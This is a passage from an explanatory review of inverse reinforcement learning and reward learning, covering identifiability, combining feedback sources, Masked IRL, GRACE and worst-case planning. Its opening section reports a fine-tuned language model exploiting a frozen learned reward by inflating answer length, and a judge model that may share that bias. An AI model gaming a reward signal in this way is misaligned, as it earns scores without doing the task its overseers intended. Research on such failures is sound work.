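Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found that a reward learned from demonstrations can fail badly once a policy optimises it. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers written by GPT-5.1 rather than by humans, half for adults and half for children. The reward was the score of a classifier trained to tell these demonstrations from the policy's answers. The classifier used eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it was.

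The classifier gave longer answers a higher score. When the team froze this first reward and trained a fine-tuned model on it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward scored a demonstration above one of the policy's answers in only about 8% of pairs. As in Reacher, where the arm learned to spin, the policy pushed a feature, in this case answer length, far beyond its range in the data.

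The team asked another language model to compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model. The win rates, with ties excluded, were:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Frozen reward, with length | 58.1% |
| Refitted reward, with length | 85.8% |
| Frozen reward, without length | 83.7% |
| Refitted reward, without length | 84.6% |

Training on the frozen reward undid much of the benefit of simple imitation. Refitting the classifier to the policy's latest answers stopped the growth in length, and removing length from the features worked almost as well. The frozen-reward test differs from the retraining test in PointMaze because the team froze the first reward instead of the last, which could have a different fault. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's signal weakens as the policy approaches the demonstrations.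 If the policy matched them perfectly, the best classifier would give every answer the same score, as GAIL's does.

### What takes the place of the true reward?

Researchers have no known true reward to compare a general-purpose reward model against, so they evaluate it with substitutes such as its agreement with held-out comparisons, scores from another reward model, and a judge model's assessments of the trained policy.

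A learned reward can agree with held-out comparisons and still be bad, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks. In their summarising experiment, Zeng and colleagues used a reward model trained on human comparisons as the "ground truth", but that model has errors of its own. A judge model may share the learned reward's faults. If both favour long answers, a policy that exploits the reward will appear to improve. Wiliński and colleagues warn that some of their gains may come from their judge's preferences in style or length.

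Without a true reward, researchers also can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the learned reward or from a wrong label. To avoid this, they could treat a fixed reward model as the true reward and use it to generate both demonstrations and comparisons for the same prompts. They could then measure how far each learned reward is from the true one and train new policies on each learned reward. The toxicity experiments had a known reward but didn't compare the two kinds of data, while the RewardBench results cover both kinds but have no known reward.

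## What reduces the error?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the source of the error. Collecting more data won't correct a wrong model of human choice. If the data lack information, such as about places nobody visited, a better model won't supply it, but a researcher can add another kind of data or collect the same kind in other situations. If a flexible reward network has learned a coincidental pattern in the data, the researcher can limit what the reward depends on or write it in a form that people can read. Some ambiguity about the reward usually remains, and a robot can take it into account when it chooses actions.

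### Combining sources with different blind spots

Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. Suppose three destinations, A, B and C, are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the learner already knows the values of A and C. If an error-free labeller ranks B between them, the learner can infer only that B is worth between 0 and 3. If an optimal demonstrator goes to B rather than take a bus that ends at A or C with equal probability, the learner can infer that B is worth at least 1.5, but B could still be worth more than A. Together, the two sources show that B is worth between 1.5 and 3.

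The condition often fails because most sources have similar blind spots within a single environment. In theory, unlimited noisy comparisons of clips reveal everything that demonstrations can, but comparisons are limited in practice, so demonstrations can still help.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations in the garden reveal only that crossing the flowerbed is worse than going round it by 4.1. Let $p$ be the penalty for the flowerbed and $D$ the reward for the dock, and assume that all other rewards are 0. Then

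$$-p + 0.9D - 0.81D = -4.1.$$

A penalty of 5 and a reward of 10 satisfy this equation, but so do a penalty of 4.1 and a reward of 0. Now suppose the gardener also steers the robot in a second garden, where the path is one stretch longer. Going round is worth less there, so the gardener crosses in 16.2% of runs instead of 11.4%. With $\beta = 0.5$, this corresponds to an advantage of −3.29:

$$-p + 0.9D - 0.729D = -3.29.$$

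Subtracting the equations gives $0.081D = 0.81$, so $D$ is 10 and $p$ is 5. The learner can now infer that the gardener wants the robot to reach the dock, which it could not have inferred from any number of runs in the first garden. A mirror image of the first garden would have given the same equation, so it would not have helped.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this for maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators. Demonstrations from one environment leave shaping undetermined, but the reward function must also fit a second set from an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. If the environments differ enough, this determines the reward up to an added constant, which is harmless in a task that never ends. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized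 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward is still ambiguous if shaping with one potential in the first environment can change it in the same way as shaping with another potential in the second.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that needs only the dynamics and discount factors, so a researcher can run it before collecting any demonstrations. The test is to count how many of the equations linking the two environments are independent. Two environments with 18 states each have 36 unknowns, the value of each state in each environment, and they pass if 35 of the equations are independent. All 100 randomly generated cases passed. In a grid of 100 squares, reducing the randomness of the agent's moves from 40% in one environment to 20% in the other was enough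 to pass.

No number of environments is enough to recover the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes by itself. A gardener can't influence the weather, so their actions can't show how much they like sunshine. This ambiguity doesn't always matter for planning. In a windy grid, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the true reward, but demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to plan correctly for any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, they recovered the exact reward after assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known features.

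A reward can be identifiable in theory and still be hard to estimate. In the two gardens, the learner finds $D$ by dividing by 0.081, so an error of 0.1 in either advantage shifts the estimate by about 1.2. The gardener would need roughly 400 runs in each garden before the difference between 11.4% and 16.2% was twice its standard error. Cao and colleagues similarly warn about nearly redundant equations.

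The learner also has to know the dynamics and the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied demonstrators who discount future rewards by different, unknown amounts. In a toy task with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors tried had a reward function that fit the demonstrations, but about 40% of these reward functions did badly in new tasks.

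A researcher who can design the tasks can learn much more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that a few well-chosen environments remove the ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed it by adding known rewards to the task. Suppose a state's reward lies between −1 and 1, and an optimal demonstrator can either stay there or leave for a state worth 0. If the demonstrator stays, the reward is at least 0. The researcher then subtracts 0.5 from the state's reward, and if the demonstrator now leaves, the original reward is between 0 and 0.5. Each task halves the range for every state at once, so ten tasks determine all the rewards to within 0.001, however many states there are.

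Letting the learner choose its tasks requires someone who will demonstrate perfectly in a series of artificial ones, and few researchers can rebuild a road or a hospital ward to create them. When the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues' method can't guarantee that the learner finds the reward, but it limits the number of serious mistakes. This limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown rewards. A person also has to notice each mistake and demonstrate the right behaviour.

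### Adding rankings and comparisons

Ranking existing demonstrations is often easier than collecting new ones. If the gardener marks the 11 runs across the flowerbed as worse than the other 89, the learner finds out which route is better without modeling the gardener's mistakes. The learner finds out nothing about the dock from these marks, since every run ends there. Ranking also requires demonstrations that differ in quality, so uniformly expert runs give the gardener little to rank.

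Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, generated such rankings automatically. They first trained a policy to imitate human players, then trained it further with Christiano and colleagues' method of learning from comparisons. In some experiments they also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the human players and labelled the human clip in each pair as better. With 500 initial comparisons, this produced 1,000 extra labels without extra human labelling time. In the game Private Eye, ordinary comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone, and the automatic labels prevented this. The labels assume that the human players are better than the early agent, an assumption that would be unsafe with poor demonstrators.

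Across nine games, mostly with a synthetic labeller, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because random exploration seldom produces behaviour worth comparing. Demonstrations lead the agent to more informative situations, so they improve coverage even where they add nothing in theory. A single recorded game was often enough for a clear improvement.

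However, demonstrations made no significant difference in several games and worsened performance in Enduro, where the humans played relatively poorly. The scores also come from policies trained alongside the reward, so they don't show whether the final reward could train a new policy. The adversarial rewards failed that test in PointMaze.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that a robot learns most efficiently if it collects demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. People give demonstrations without considering what the robot has already learned, so a demonstration is equally useful at any time. But the robot can choose better questions after it has seen some demonstrations. It stops asking when the expected benefit of another answer doesn't justify the person's time.

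The questions also have to be answerable. If a car's passenger is known to prefer merging at between 20 and 30 mph, asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better could halve the range, but no passenger could tell the difference. The method therefore looks for questions that are both informative and easy to answer.

In simulations, Palan and colleagues found that an earlier version of this approach was significantly more efficient than comparisons alone. The approach needs a list of relevant features, because it learns only their weights. It also needs demonstrations that reflect what the person wants, which even a skilled demonstrator may not provide. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites evidence, for example, that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

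### Instructions that say what matters

A demonstration shows what someone did but not which parts of the situation mattered to them. If a person guides a robot arm around a laptop and past a colleague, the arm could learn to avoid the laptop, stay close to the colleague or move in curves. Adding an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" rules out most of these possibilities.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used such instructions to restrict a reward network. Their robot arm hands over a mug of coffee, and 19 numbers describe the positions and angles of everything involved. A large language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). Training then adds a penalty to the usual IRL loss:

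$$\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\big|,$$

where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. The penalty grows if the reward changes when an irrelevant number does. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but it worked poorly when the language model made mistakes, because the network could never recover a number that had been deleted wrongly.

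In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an IRL method that gave the network the instruction without the penalty. On a real robot arm, its regret was 44.8% lower than the IRL method's, or 59.4% lower with perfect masks. The team measured regret by using the learned reward to choose among recorded movements. A policy that can search for new movements might reveal errors that this test misses.

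When the instruction was clear, the language model found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were not. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half were irrelevant. That share fell to about 30% when a language model clarified the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest route to work out what the person was avoiding. The clarified instructions were right 76.4% of the time.

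The method requires a state made of quantities a language model can recognise, so it wouldn't work directly on camera images. It also can't correct a reward that uses a relevant quantity in the wrong way. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, for example, the spoon's position was relevant, but the network wrongly rewarded moving it past the mouth.

### Rewards that people can read

A mistake like that would be easier to notice in a few lines of code than in a neural network. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write reward functions in Python. The model receives situations from expert and random runs and writes several candidate programs. The loss from adversarial IRL measures how well each program separates expert situations from the others. The language model then revises the better programs using the cases they got wrong. In some tasks, a policy also trains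 on the best program, and the policy's runs become new examples of what not to reward.

The team tested this in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks such as opening doors and fetching objects. They compared GRACE with GAIL, which had 2,000 expert runs per task to GRACE's eight. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded:

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
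| Pick up an object at a given location | 21% | 0% | 26% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

In these tasks, the team finished each GRACE reward before training a policy on it, so the results show that the rewards can be used to train new policies. The gap from the true reward was largest in the task of opening the matching door. The team invented this task so that the language model could not have been trained on public code for it. The larger gap there suggests that GRACE's success on the other tasks may depend partly on the model having been trained on code for them.

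GRACE also did well with some simulated robots. On the four-legged Ant, its policies had an average return of up to 6,085, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 expert runs. On the more complex Humanoid, GAIL did better, with 6,521 against 5,921. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles long lists of numbers poorly, and consider neural networks better suited to inputs such as images. Finding a reward for each robot took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

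Someone reading the reward code could notice a line that rewards fast joint movement, or a distance that should be positive on both sides of the mouth. But if several sensible rewards fit the demonstrations, reading the code can't show which one the expert had in mind. Shaping can also make a correct reward look wrong, for example by giving a negative number for reaching the goal. Some problems appear only in training. In the task with two doors, an early GRACE reward was correct, but policies got stuck until the language model rewrote it to reward progress. Sapora and colleagues measured how often later programs reused earlier functions, but they didn't test whether people could find errors in the code.

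### Acting under the ambiguity that remains

A robot doesn't have to bet on one reward function from the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$. It can follow the worst-case rule of Lazzati and Metelli, who call the loss that remains the uninformativeness of the data for the task:

$$\mathcal{I} = \min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\; L(r,x),$$

where $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing option $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

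Suppose a fallen tree blocks the garden path, so the robot can only cross the flowerbed or wait at the gate for a return of 0. The robot knows that the dock is worth 10, but the data show only that the flowerbed penalty is between 2 and 12. Crossing is then worth between 7 and −3. Always crossing could lose 3, and always waiting could lose 7. If the robot crosses with probability 0.7, its expected loss is at most 2.1 whatever the penalty is. No other policy has a lower maximum, so the uninformativeness is 2.1.

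Caution can reduce the robot's reward. If the true penalty is 5, crossing is worth 4, and the cautious robot loses 1.2 on average because it waits 30% of the time. A robot that picked any penalty below 9 from the feasible set would always cross and lose nothing, while one that picked 12 would wait and lose 4. The measure can also be used to decide when another question is worth asking. If the gardener says, without error, that crossing is better than waiting, the penalty can't exceed 9, so always crossing is safe and the uninformativeness falls to zero.

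Lazzati and Metelli demonstrated the approach on a simulated road, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the difference in return could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the cautious estimate had the right sign, but the feedback was not enough to establish even which policy the person preferred.

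The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, and a wrong behavioural model can exclude it. The user must also bound the rewards, since the worst loss may otherwise be unlimited, especially in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli keep them between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, compares two given policies in small environments. It doesn't find the most cautious policy for a task, and they leave algorithms for other problems to future work.
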